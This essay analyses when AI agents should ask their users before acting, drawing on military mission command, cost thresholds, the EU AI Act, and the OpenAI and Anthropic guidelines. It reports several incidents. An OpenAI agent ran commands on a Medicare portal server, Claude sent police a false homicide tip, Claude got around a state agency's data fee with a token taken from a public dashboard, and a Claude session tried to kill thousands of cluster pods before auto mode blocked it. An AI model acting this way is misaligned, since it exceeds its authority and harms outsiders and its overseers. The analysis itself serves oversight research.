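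Shattuck points out that this is hard because subordinates need the intent statement only when events depart from the plan, and by then the circumstances the commander had in mind have changed. A firm could run his test on an AI agent at little expense. An employee would write an instruction, invent twenty surprises, note what she would want done about each, and compare her notes with what the agent does. The surprises should include some where she would want the agent to stop and ask.

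### Preaching initiative and practising control

Armies often fail to follow their own doctrine. "What we do, in practice, is we micromanage," Milley said in 2017. A scholar at the Army War College told Breaking Defense about four-star generals who wanted the radio frequency of a single platoon they were watching on drone video. Good communications make delegation less necessary, but they also tempt senior officers to take decisions that others are better placed to make. The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (2019) warns that calling for less micromanagement while still issuing detailed orders can leave people disillusioned. Sjøgren and Nilsson found a similar gap between doctrine and practice in interviews with 33 senior NATO leaders. They recommend simpler language and exercises that let officers practise taking risks.

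Fear of punishment also discourages initiative, because officers who doubt that the Army will stand by them if things go badly have good reason to ask permission. Milley said that subordinates who achieve the intent should get a medal and those who fail should lose their jobs, though he allowed that less important failures could serve as lessons. Another War College scholar asked whether the Army would stand by an officer whose initiative led to heavy casualties while communications were cut.

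An employee who can watch every step her agent takes may be tempted, like the generals, to approve each one. If she does this after writing a careful statement of intent, she spends time on both and gains little from the statement.

### The storage instruction, rewritten

Instead of typing "clear out the old customer files", the employee could write:

> Purpose: The sales team needs space on the shared drive from Monday, and the firm must not lose any record it may need.
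>
> Key tasks: Move former customers' folders to the archive and keep a list of where each one came from.
>
> End state: By Friday evening, the shared drive holds only current customers' folders, and the accounts team can open every old record in the archive.
>
> Limits: Do not delete anything, give anyone new access to a folder, or send anything outside the firm.
>
> If you find signs of a lawsuit, an audit or a request to erase data, leave that folder where it is and tell me at once. Also tell me if you are going to miss the Friday deadline.
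>
> If I don't answer, carry on with the other folders.

This changes what the agent has to ask:

| The agent's question | Under the new instruction |
|---|---|
| Should I delete or archive the files? | No need to ask, because she has ruled out deletion |
| What should I call the archive folder? | No need to ask, because the agent can choose |
| This customer left but still owes money. Is she a "former" customer? | Probably no need to ask, because accounts can open her record either way |
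| What about the lawsuit in folder 160? | The agent reports it, leaves the folder alone and continues |
| The archive is full. May I use an outside storage company? | The agent must ask, because this would break a limit |
| A customer wants her data erased. Who can approve that? | The agent must ask, because it has no authority to delete |
| May the employee give this order at all? | The agent must ask if it has reason for doubt, because she can't pass on authority she lacks |

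The agent asks fewer questions, mostly because it no longer asks about method, and most of its remaining questions are about limits and authority. The lawsuit no longer delays work on the other 199 folders. The list of things to report should also help, because the agents in *PersonaCUABench* were better at following explicit requests to be consulted than at noticing omissions. But the list can't cover what the employee hasn't thought of, so the agent still has to recognise exceptional information by itself.

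The statement also takes time to write. If her time is worth $60 an hour, ten minutes of writing costs $10, as much as two questions at $5 each. For a job with only one real ambiguity, she would do better to let the agent ask "delete or archive?". The statement is worth writing if it replaces more than two questions, prevents an expensive mistake or can be reused next quarter. It is also more useful to someone who runs several agents. *first contact* (2026), a blog post about AI coding tools, suggests that users are moving from section commander, who leads one small group of soldiers, to platoon commander, who leads several.

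The agent could draft the statement for her to correct, much as Sherman sent his plan to Grant. That would save her time, but she might skim it, as people do with other plans they approve in advance.

### What an AI agent lacks

Mission command relies on competent subordinates, shared training, mutual trust and accountability. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists which of its principles machines can meet, using ratings from a 2020 analysis. In these ratings, machines can meet competence and risk acceptance, but not mutual trust. Shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative are rated "yes and no", depending on the context.

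Some of those ratings look dated. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that agents based on language models bring initiative and interpretation to military systems, since they can turn an instruction or an intent into a series of tasks. But the rating for risk acceptance seems too generous. Hepworth and colleagues justify it by saying that machines can quantify risk, but a commander who accepts a risk is also responsible for the result, and an overconfident agent would quantify the risk badly.

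An agent's competence is harder to infer than an officer's. Nichols (2026), a US Air Force cyber officer, notes in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. He therefore wants the military to certify agents task by task. He also reports that the dozens of agents he runs at home as a hobby can follow a commander's intent, but this is weak evidence because, as he acknowledges, only he audits the results.

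Soldiers learn a common vocabulary and procedures, though Shattuck's officers still disagreed about what "delay" meant. An AI agent knows the ordinary meaning of "clear out" but not how this firm uses it. The firm can partly make up for this with a glossary, its retention schedule and a record of past corrections. Supervisors need training as well. An article in War on the Rocks criticizes current military manuals for teaching operators only to approve or veto an autonomous aircraft's pre-programmed actions, and proposes an "agent manual" on supervision.

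In an army, commanders delegate more to subordinates who have earned their trust, and subordinates take more initiative when they trust their commanders to support them after honest mistakes. A commander can gain confidence in a machine through testing, but Hepworth and colleagues point out that the machine does not trust her in return. That may matter less than it seems, because an agent has no career to protect. Training could still discourage initiative, since a developer who penalised every unapproved action would probably get an agent that asked about everything.

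Accountability is the hardest thing to replace. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes delegation, including to AI agents, as a process that can transfer responsibility and accountability along with authority. Army doctrine lets commanders delegate authority but never responsibility. Nichols agrees with the Army, arguing that when one agent gives tasks to another, the human commander still answers for all of them. He adds that copies of one model can fail together, whereas one soldier's bad day doesn't affect a thousand others. The Army's rule suits AI agents better, because a firm can't discipline a program. If the storage agent hands the folders to five subagents, the people who deployed it should still answer for what all five do.

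### Acting or waiting when nobody answers

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their approach with a fictional robot vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle offers the commander three routes, and she chooses a partly hidden one. She tells it to put concealment before speed, and to notify her with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey. When dust makes the vehicle easier to spot, it slows down, which adds 2 to 3%, and informs her. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through at first, so it takes the detour. She approves once the message reaches her.

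The vehicle acts much as Army doctrine would want, since a delay could kill the soldier. But the commander's order didn't specify whether the vehicle had to wait for her reply or what it should do if it lost contact. The story is fiction, so its good ending doesn't show that the order was adequate. A real order should specify both in advance, as the last line of the rewritten storage instruction does.

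Burak Oktenli, in a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, recommends the opposite default for high-stakes actions. Software outside the AI model would hold each such action for a limited time and cancel it if no authorisation arrived. Oktenli wants this check outside the model because an attacker can persuade a model to ignore its own limits. In an intrusion disclosed in November 2025, attackers had convinced a model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. For low-stakes, reversible actions, such as collecting more sensor data, Oktenli would let the system act alone. *Synthesized Command & Control* instead proposes building the commander's intent and limits into the AI system itself. A developer could do both, using intent to guide the agent's choices and external software to enforce the limits.

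The Army tells subordinates to act when in doubt because an enemy can exploit any delay and it has trained them to use their judgement. An office agent rarely faces an enemy and hasn't had years of training in the firm's business. It should therefore act on an uncertain interpretation of its instructions only when it can undo the result or when waiting would clearly do more harm.

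## Who sets the threshold when others bear the risk

The person who instructs an agent usually decides how often it may interrupt her. Each question takes up her time, but if the agent makes a mistake because it didn't ask, people who have never used it may bear part of the loss. In the storage case, these people are the former customers whose records are in the two hundred folders.

Suppose, with new made-up figures, that there is a 10% chance that deleting the folders is a mistake. A mistake would cost the employee $30 in extra work and the customers $200 in total, because some would have to prove again that they had paid a bill. Answering the agent's question takes $5 of her time, and her answer is always right. Asking therefore saves her $3 on average and the customers $20. Since she loses an average of $2 per question, it would be sensible for her to turn such questions off, even though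 each one saves her and the customers $18 more on average than it costs.

If *c* is the cost of asking, the agent should ask when the chance of a mistake is above

private threshold = c / (loss to the user) = 5/30 = 16.7%

social threshold = c / (loss to everyone) = 5/230 = 2.2%

Between 2.2% and 16.7%, the employee wants the agent to act when it should ask. If she bore the whole loss, the two thresholds would be the same, and others would have little reason to interfere with her choice.

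Together, the two hundred customers would gain by paying her $5 to answer the question, but each stands to lose only ten cents on average, and none knows the agent exists.

The social threshold also has limits. It relies on the employee's answer to protect the customers, but she might approve a deletion that suits her and hurts them. It also allows savings elsewhere to offset a customer's losses. If asking cost $30, an agent using this threshold would delete the records without asking, but a firm that had promised not to destroy records without telling the customers would still have to tell them.

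### The Medicare portal and the police tip

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the safeguards usual in the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server run its instructions. It read parts of the program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it reached patient records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

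OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) puts the whole delay at 84 days. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response.

The other case began with a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On 18 July it came to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model as writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model never to log in,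 enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 or 8 October, depending on the account. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic called the impact of such cases minimal, but luck was part of the reason. A more convincing tip could have sent detectives to the wrong street or given a family false hope.

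A check-in with the user might not have protected the people affected in the Medicare case, because there may have been nobody to ask. The agent was acting during internal training and evaluation, and OpenAI found the breach by reviewing what it called "billions" of runs. If a billion runs had each stopped for one five-second question, one person would have needed almost 700 years of full-time work to answer them all.

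If a researcher had been watching and the agent had asked whether it could run commands on the server, the researcher could have stopped it, protecting Services Australia just as well as a refusal from the agency itself. But the researcher could not have authorised the commands, because the server did not belong to OpenAI. When an action puts an outsider at risk, asking the user adds a chance to stop it but can't replace the outsider's permission. Even that chance may be poor, since the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused so few dangerous commands.

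A check-in would probably have worked better in Philadelphia, because anyone asked to approve sending the police this tip about a murder would have seen the problem. But an agent trying out tasks on random webpages would have had to ask constantly, and Anthropic could have prevented the tip more easily by blocking form submissions or using saved copies of the pages. Anthropic has since moved some of its public evaluations offline and stopped others.

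Both incidents happened while a developer was running its own agent, so they are poor evidence of what ordinary users would choose. They do show that a developer may bear little of the immediate risk when it runs an agent on other people's websites. The developers later apologized and received bad publicity, but only because the incidents became public.

### Who could set the threshold

Five parties could plausibly decide when an agent has to stop:

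| Who decides | What they know best | What they gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The task and what she meant by it | Saves time when the agent asks less, and bears part of the loss from a mistake |
| The deploying organisation | Its contracts, its data and who else relies on its systems | Gets more work done, but answers to its customers |
| The developer | How the agent fails across many users | Sells an agent that interrupts less, but loses trust after an incident |
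| A regulator | Harms reported across many companies | Takes the blame for accidents, but rarely for wasted time |
| The people affected | What a mistake would do to them | Bear the loss and pay nothing for the question |

The user has the best claim to set the threshold when she is the only one at risk. She knows which of her files matter, and a threshold that someone else sets too low wastes her time. She can also bypass it, as many Claude Code users have done by switching off permission prompts. When other people are at risk, the objection to letting her decide is that she loses $2 on every question that would protect them, which gives her a reason to prefer fewer questions.

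An organisation bears more of the losses than the user does. Suppose that unhappy customers would take $70 of business elsewhere after a wrongful deletion. The firm's threshold is then 5/100, or 5%, much closer to the social threshold than the employee's 16.7%. Harm to colleagues also counts as the organisation's loss. Anthropic describes a session inside the company in which Claude tried to shut down processes on about two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs, and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode blocked the attempt. An engineer might not care about losing somebody else's training job, but the company would bear the loss whoever was running the job.

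The firm still benefits from faster work while strangers bear some of the risk. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more code changes. Part of that gap may exist because keener programmers adopt auto mode first, but the figure gives managers a reason to prefer fewer interruptions.

Developers can see patterns that no single customer could. A firm whose agent submits one strange form may blame bad luck, while the developer can find the same behaviour in a thousand logs and correct it for everyone. But the developer doesn't know that folder 160 matters, and it has a product to sell. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's product site, Vorwerck (2026) advertises that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. This benefits a customer only if the interruptions it removes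 were unnecessary.

A regulator can bind both developers and users, and can act for people who don't know they are at risk. It is also slow, and its power stops at the border. The Australian government now has a stronger case for the AI safety law it wants to introduce in 2027, but that law will have to bind companies on another continent. Regulators may also require agents to ask too often, because the public notices a wrecked database but not a million people each losing five minutes a day to questions.

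The people affected have the strongest moral claim to set the threshold, since they bear the loss. But they would also set it badly, because questions cost them nothing and they would want the agent to ask whenever there was any risk at all. At a 0.1% chance of a mistake, a question would cost the employee $5 and save everyone a total of 23 cents on average. An agent also can't poll two hundred former customers before it tidies a drive.

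The people who bear the risk can, however, set conditions on what they own. An owner who adds a login page, charges a fee or locks a folder has decided who may have access, and on what terms, before any agent arrives. A security flaw does not change those terms, so finding a way into the Medicare server gave the agent no more right to enter it.

### Combining their powers

Neither the user nor the people affected would choose 2.2%, so a workable arrangement has to divide the decision. The simplest one lets users set thresholds for actions that affect only themselves and has developers impose a minimum for actions that affect others. OpenAI's Model Spec already has top-ranked rules that no user can override. Auto mode's hard denials are easier to avoid, because a user can leave auto mode or run the command herself.

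A minimum rule like this depends on the agent recognising when an action affects outsiders. The reviewers that Yang and colleagues tested often approved deleting other people's files because nothing showed them who owned the files. Developers would therefore do better to tie the rule to actions that software can detect, such as sending a message outside the firm, submitting a form or running commands on a server not on the firm's list. Either of the last two triggers would have caught one of the 2026 cases. Software outside the model should enforce the rule, since the model might not follow it. Fortune mentions a separate incident in which a Claude model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before it submitted them.

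Any such minimum would also require too many approvals in some settings. A support agent that answers five hundred customers a day would trigger the message rule five hundred times, and whoever approved the messages would soon stop reading them. The developer could let an organisation replace the prompts with a narrow standing permission, such as permission to send order updates to the customer who placed the order, if the organisation accepts responsibility for it.

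Organisation-wide settings can move the threshold either way. Administrators can choose Claude Code's default mode for everyone or turn auto mode off. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering there, configured it not to approve Slack messages, emails or anything else that communicates with another person.

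Other engineers whom Vorwerck interviewed make a similar distinction. Kai Zhou, at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all the code he writes but goes back to manual review when the work touches other teams. When he has Claude review a colleague's code, he reads each review before it goes out. Chad Kunsman, at the business software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that "ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," and he checks every action by hand when a session can change live systems.

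These are satisfied customers whom Anthropic chose to feature, so they don't show how most engineers behave. But their habits suggest that people will accept more interruptions to protect others when those others can complain. A colleague who gets a careless review knows whose name is on it and can object, while a former customer whose record has disappeared may never learn that an agent was involved. An engineer therefore has less reason to accept interruptions to protect the customer.

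### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those of people other than the user. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act also requires deploying organisations to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

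Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, but it sets no general threshold for when a system must check in. It requires prior confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

The duty also covers only high-risk systems. These include systems for listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits, and safety components of certain regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be covered, but one that tidies a shared drive would not. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even if they had been in force, they would probably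 not have covered the Medicare or Philadelphia cases, because neither agent was performing a listed use and the harm occurred outside the EU.

Within its scope, Article 14 changes whose interests the overseer has to consider. A recruiter who supervises a ranking agent has to consider the applicants' interests as well as her own deadline. The Act gives her the power to stop the system. But she still works for the company that wants the vacancy filled, and whether she has time to use that power depends largely on how much other work the company gives her.

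### Making the user pay for the harm

Liability tries to close the gap between the two thresholds by changing what the user or her firm stands to lose. Let *r* be the share of the customers' loss that she expects to pay, after allowing for the chance that they never find out or never sue. Asking is now worthwhile to her when

3 + 20r > 5

which means when *r* is above 10%. So liability can produce the right choice here even if most injured customers recover nothing. If only one in twenty of them traces the loss to the firm and recovers it, however, *r* is 5% and she switches the question off again.

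This makes liability depend on disclosure. Services Australia and the Philadelphia police learned of the agents' actions only when the developers told them. A developer that expects to pay for whatever it discloses has a reason to disclose less, so a law that imposes liability also needs a duty to report, with a penalty for concealment that exceeds what the developer would save by concealing.

The form of liability matters too. If the employee is liable only when the agent failed to ask, she will want a prompt for everything, just as a developer would. If she pays for the harm either way, a question is worth her time only when it makes harm less likely. But she then also pays for accidents that no reasonable question would have prevented, which could discourage a small firm from using an agent that does far more good than harm. A firm that can't afford to pay a large judgment has less to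 fear than the formula implies.

### When the user's yes is not enough

All these arrangements adjust how often the agent asks its user, but some decisions are not the user's to make. Bot Mutiny reports that in one of the cases Anthropic disclosed, Claude Mythos 5 was helping a company researcher with a statistics project and needed data that a state agency charges for. It got around the fee by using an access token taken from the agency's public dashboard. Even if the researcher had approved using the token, that would not have waived the fee. Claude could have asked whether the researcher would pay it, which the researcher could have answered.

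Sometimes the user can show that the outsider has agreed. A security tester may have a contract that allows her to break into a client's server, and an agent that refused to help her would be useless to her. The agent should ask for the contract and check that it covers this server, because her own approval can't replace the client's. She might present a forged contract, so developers have a reason to verify such customers in advance for the most dangerous work. If no permission exists and the action would intrude on someone else's property, the agent should refuse and tell her how to ask the owner.

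Once the harm has happened, it is too late to refuse, and the people affected need to be told. Services Australia could not repair a weakness it didn't know about, and for 84 days anyone else who found it could have used it. OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation first, and now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It sent its email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone at the agency dealt with it. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI would have helped more by sending an early, incomplete notice to someone who could act on it.

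The agent should normally tell the employee, or the firm's records manager if the employee is the problem, and leave the firm to send such a notice to its customers. An agent that contacts outsiders itself could repeat the damage of the Philadelphia tip, which an agent sent to the police unasked. For example, a storage agent might mistake an accounting error for fraud and write to the authorities.

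Another weakness is that OpenAI and Anthropic each searched their own logs and decided when to disclose what they found. Outside review addresses this. Conrad Stosz, of the AI oversight lab Transluce, welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification. Anthropic has built tools that blocked all the disclosed cases in its own tests, but this was an easy test because the designers already knew the cases. Outsiders could test the tools on cases the designers had never seen, as Apollo Research did with auto mode.

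An outside reviewer could not approve every action individually, and giving a stranger access to the logs creates a privacy risk. The reviewer could instead sample the actions that reached outsiders without a check-in, and ask those outsiders what the actions had cost them and whether they would have objected. A developer needs those answers to estimate the customers' $20, which neither the employee nor the agent can know.

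## Candidate standards compared on hard cases

A developer who has estimated what a mistake would cost, and who would bear it, still has to give the agent a rule to follow. There are six plausible candidates:

| Standard | Rule | What the storage agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Ask when you expect the answer to improve the result by more than the question costs | Asks "delete or archive?", unless a backup makes mistakes cheap |
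| Authority | Ask when nobody entitled to permit the action has done so | Asks whoever may dispose of records, however sure it is of the employee's wishes |
| Reversibility | Ask before any action you can't undo | Moves the folders, then asks before deleting them |
| Reasonable agent | Ask when a competent, honest person in your place would | Asks, because the ambiguity is obvious and the employee is at her desk |
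| Fixed list | Ask before every action on this list, and before no other | Asks if somebody listed permanent deletion |
| User's setting | Ask as often as the user has chosen | Asks in manual mode, but perhaps not in auto mode |

Some of these standards leave gaps even in easy cases. The authority rule doesn't help an agent choose between a dawn flight and a more expensive one if its principal has authorised either. Under the reversibility rule, an agent could take thirty actions using the wrong table for a quarterly report without asking, because it can start the report again. The rules also require different abilities. An agent has to estimate probabilities and possible gains and losses to weigh the value of an answer, but to follow a list it only has to recognise when an action is on it.

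### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec required the assistant and the user to agree on which sub-goals the assistant could pursue, which side effects were acceptable, and when it had to pause. OpenAI wanted software to record this agreement, including the permitted tools, a deadline and a maximum cost. When a shutdown timer ran out, the assistant had to stop until someone confirmed a new agreement. Any subagents had to keep to the same limits. These rules combine two standards, authority and the user's setting. The spec also forbade high-risk activities, such as hacking and self-modification, unless an instruction explicitly authorised them, which is similar to a fixed list.

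The 2025 provisions on side effects relied mainly on reversibility. The assistant was supposed to back up data or do a trial run before an irreversible step, and to prefer changes it could reverse itself over changes the user would have to reverse. OpenAI revised this principle in the version of 29 October 2026, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) compares the two versions. GPT, as the document now calls the model, needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that would burden the user much more than the request implies, or that would affect other people more than social norms allow. This rule combines the authority standard with the reasonable-agent standard.

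OpenAI also moved the principle from the "root" level, which nobody can override, to the "user" level, which an explicit instruction can override. Mowshowitz regrets this, though he reports a response from Claude Opus that the change made no practical difference, given what users could already do. That reasoning is more convincing for effects on the user than for effects on other people, because the user may now be able to waive other people's protection unless a higher-ranked rule applies.

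Under the 2025 text, the assistant was to assume, when instructions were unclear, that users want roughly what an "average, reasonable human being" would want. This resembles the reasonable-agent standard, but it imagines a typical user instead of a typical agent. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, the current guidance on using context is that the model should disclose its assumption or ask if something is unclear, sensitive or costly. In the document's example, an agent that automatically pays bills asks before paying one whose bank details have changed.

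A new root-level principle requires GPT to cooperate with people who have the authority to monitor, correct or stop it, even when it is confident that they are wrong. All this describes intended behaviour, and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the rulebook.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* relies more on user settings. Users can choose to always allow an action, require approval for it, or block it, so Claude might read a calendar freely but ask before sending an invitation. A firm can add a fixed rule, such as flagging any expense over $100. For everything else, Anthropic relies on trained judgement. During training, it puts Claude in ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. A model trained only on such situations would probably learn to over-ask,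 so it also needs practice with clear instructions that it should follow without asking.

OpenAI draws on all six standards. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's guidance on side effects as a "decision rubric", a set of considerations to balance, and does not claim to offer a single mechanical rule. But an agent can't tell from a set of considerations which one should take priority. OpenAI also ranks instructions by who gave them, but that ranking doesn't determine how much speed an agent should give up to keep an action reversible.

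### The argument for a single standard

Someone who favours the value of information can reply that the other five standards are shortcuts to it. An undo button matters because it makes mistakes cheaper. A list stores the results of sums that the developer did beforehand, and a user who turns off prompts has put a high price on her attention. So an agent that can do the sum itself should do it. The argument has four premises:

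1. All the costs and benefits fit on one scale.
2. The agent's probabilities are reliable.
3. The agent can list the questions worth asking.
4. The person it asks is entitled to settle the matter.

A single scale is hard to use because people often can't agree on a price. Suppose a firm can say only that leaking a customer's record does between $100 and $10,000 of harm. A $5 question is then worth asking when the chance of a leak is above 5% on the low figure, or above 0.05% on the high one. For any chance in between, the answer depends on which figure the firm uses. Defenders of the formula can point out, as Horvitz did, that any threshold implies a price, even if the firm declines to name one. But the firm's willingness to trade a customer's privacy for an employee's time at that price doesn't show that the trade is permissible. A single scale is safest when the person interrupted by the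 question is also the one who would be harmed by the mistake.

Reliable probabilities are also hard to get. A developer can correct an overconfident agent using its past results, but this takes a long record when mistakes are rare. Suppose a mistake costs $500 and a question costs $5, so the agent should ask when the chance of a mistake is above 1%. An agent with a 3% error rate would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of handling 100 similar cases without a mistake, so a clean record of that length can't rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence. That would take about 300 cases without a mistake.

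The best reply is that every standard depends on the agent's judgement at some point, and an agent can also be wrong about whether it can undo an action. Still, a developer can often check whether a command permanently deletes files by running it on a copy, whereas she needs hundreds of outcomes to find out whether a 1% estimate should have been 3%.

### Questions the agent has not thought of

The formula ranks only the questions the agent has thought of, so the agent behaves as if the answer to any other question were worthless.

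A storage agent might consider asking whether to delete or archive records and whether to keep a record of what it deletes. It gets clear answers to both, correctly calculates that no other question on its list is worth asking, and deletes the records of a customer who is suing the firm. Better calibration on the listed questions would not have helped, because the agent never considered a lawsuit. It would have missed that question even if asking took no time or effort. The GPT models that Trinh and colleagues tested had much the same problem.

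One remedy is to have the model propose more questions, but attempts by the same model may share blind spots. Suppose the model thinks of the lawsuit in 30% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, ten will all miss it about 3% of the time. But suppose the model can't think of the lawsuit at all in 40% of situations, and thinks of it half the time in the others. Each attempt still has a 30% chance of success overall, but ten will all miss the lawsuit about 40% of the time. Consulting a different model, or reading about the firm's past accidents, might help more than further attempts.

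A stronger reply is that the agent can estimate the value of an open question, such as "is there anything I should know before I delete these?", without guessing the answer. It needs only a record of how such questions turned out. If one in fifty revealed something that saved the firm $600, an open question is worth $12 on average, more than the $5 it costs. The KnowNo robots' software had a similar safeguard, which added "an option not listed here" to every set of choices.

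This reply works well for familiar jobs, but the agent has no record to use for a job it has never done. The employee can also mention only what she knows and happens to think of. If she has answered "no" to the last thirty open questions, she may answer "no" again without thinking. A list of the customers whose records are about to disappear would help her more, because she might recognise the name of the one who is suing.

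The reversibility rule, by contrast, requires an agent to ask before any permanent deletion, so the agent will stop before it deletes the customer's folder even if it hasn't thought of lawsuits. Nobody has to predict what could go wrong, only that the damage would be hard to repair. A fixed list gives the same protection if it includes permanent deletion, but it misses whatever its writers failed to foresee. For example, Anthropic's test instructions did not rule out submitting forms, and Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip through one.

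A defender of the formula can answer that developers choose such rules because, on average, the answers are worth the interruptions. That may be right, but it changes the claim. The value of information then explains why a rule is good, while the agent follows the rule without calculating. Moral philosophers make a similar distinction about utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being. A utilitarian may produce more well-being by keeping promises out of habit than by working out the consequences each time.

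A complete list of questions doesn't help if the agent asks someone who isn't entitled to answer. A defender of the formula can add "who may approve this?" to the list, but an agent that is confident of approval will skip that question. OpenAI's current text, as Mowshowitz quotes it, forbids GPT from treating its prediction of what someone might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". The formula's fourth premise therefore has to come from outside it.

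### Four hard cases

The standards come apart in unusual situations:

- An online shop's payment system fails at 3 a.m., and nobody answers the phone.
- The employee tells the storage agent to clear out the files and adds "don't ask me anything".
- An agent makes 150 small purchases that add up to $6,000.
- The employee answers "delete or archive?" with "just do the usual".

| Standard | Night outage | "Don't ask me anything" | Small purchases | "Just do the usual" |
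|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Act if that lowers the expected loss | Ask only if a lot is at stake | Never ask, if it judges each purchase alone | Ask again if the doubt still matters |
| Authority | Wait, unless it has permission or there is an emergency | Don't delete | Ask before the total exceeds what anyone approved | Don't delete |
| Reversibility | Wait | Ask before deleting | Never ask, if each purchase is refundable | Don't delete without a clear yes |
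| Reasonable agent | Depends on the agent's instructions | Take the safe option and report | Ask after the first few | Ask again, or archive |
| Fixed list | Wait, if the repair is on the list | Ask, if deletion is on the list | Never ask, if the limit is per purchase | Unclear, since it has already asked |
| User's setting | No guidance | Never ask | Ask every time or never | No guidance |

In the outage, suppose the agent has already restarted the payment system twice, and the only repair left is to switch to a backup database. If it waits four hours for someone to wake up, the shop loses $8,000 in sales. Switching permanently loses the last ten minutes of orders, worth $300. The agent also sees a 10% chance that switching will corrupt both databases, at a cost of $40,000. The expected cost of switching is

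0.9 × $300 + 0.1 × $40,000 = $4,270

so an agent that minimises the expected loss will switch. But if the chance of corruption is really above about 19%, waiting is cheaper, and an agent that has never made this switch has little basis for its estimate.

OpenAI's 2025 text told the model to do nothing when two root-level principles conflicted. Doing nothing is often safer, but here it costs $8,000. Since lost sales alone don't make an emergency, the agent should not touch the databases without permission. It can keep phoning people and prepare the switch, so that whoever answers first can approve it within a minute. If the failed system controlled oxygen for hospital patients, waiting could kill someone, and the agent should switch. The shop could have avoided most of the dilemma by deciding in advance what its agent may do at night.

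An employee who types "don't ask me anything" has told the agent that she places a high value on her attention. An agent using the value of information might raise the price of a question from $5 to $50 and still ask her about a lawsuit, while one that follows her setting would never ask. She can waive protection against her own losses, but her instruction only limits how the agent may contact her. It doesn't give the agent the explicit and specific permission that OpenAI requires for larger side effects. The agent should archive what it can, leave alone any folder it can't safely handle, and report the lawsuit, which it can do without asking her anything. This may leave part of the job unfinished.

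An old instruction not to ask is a weaker reason to stay silent than a current one. Cornelißen notes that GPT should not turn a request made in one context into a lasting preference unless the user says so. If the employee wrote "don't ask" last month about the layout of some slides, the agent should still ask about today's deletion. 日本時事新聞 describes a Model Spec example in which a user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. GPT should check whether this is a deliberate exception. Ordering the cake at once and flatly refusing both count as violations.

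In the purchasing case, a manager has asked an agent to keep a team's software running, and the agent buys credits at $40 a time. There is a 5% chance that she doesn't want the firm to buy these credits at all. Each purchase therefore has an expected loss of $2, which is less than the $5 a question costs, so an agent that considers each purchase separately never asks. Over 150 purchases the expected loss is $300, and one question at the start would have prevented it. The formula works if the agent applies it to the whole series, but at the first purchase it may not know that 149 more will follow.

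A rule that requires approval for any purchase over $100 fails too. The maximum cost in OpenAI's 2025 record would work better because it could cover the whole job. Software should keep the running total, since an agent may lose track during a long job. The total has to include what subagents spend, because ten subagents with a $500 limit each can spend $5,000 without any of them exceeding it. Some effects have no common unit, as when an agent gives colleagues access to one folder after another. A firm could then require a review after, say, every twenty changes.

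Suppose the employee replies "just do the usual", and the storage agent thinks there is a 40% chance that the employee wants the files kept. If a wrongful deletion costs $500 and needless archiving costs $30, a clear answer is worth 0.6 × $30 = $18, so a second $5 question is worthwhile. If the agent then finds that the firm has archived such files every year, the chance might rise to 90%. A clear answer would then be worth only $3, so the agent should archive without asking again.

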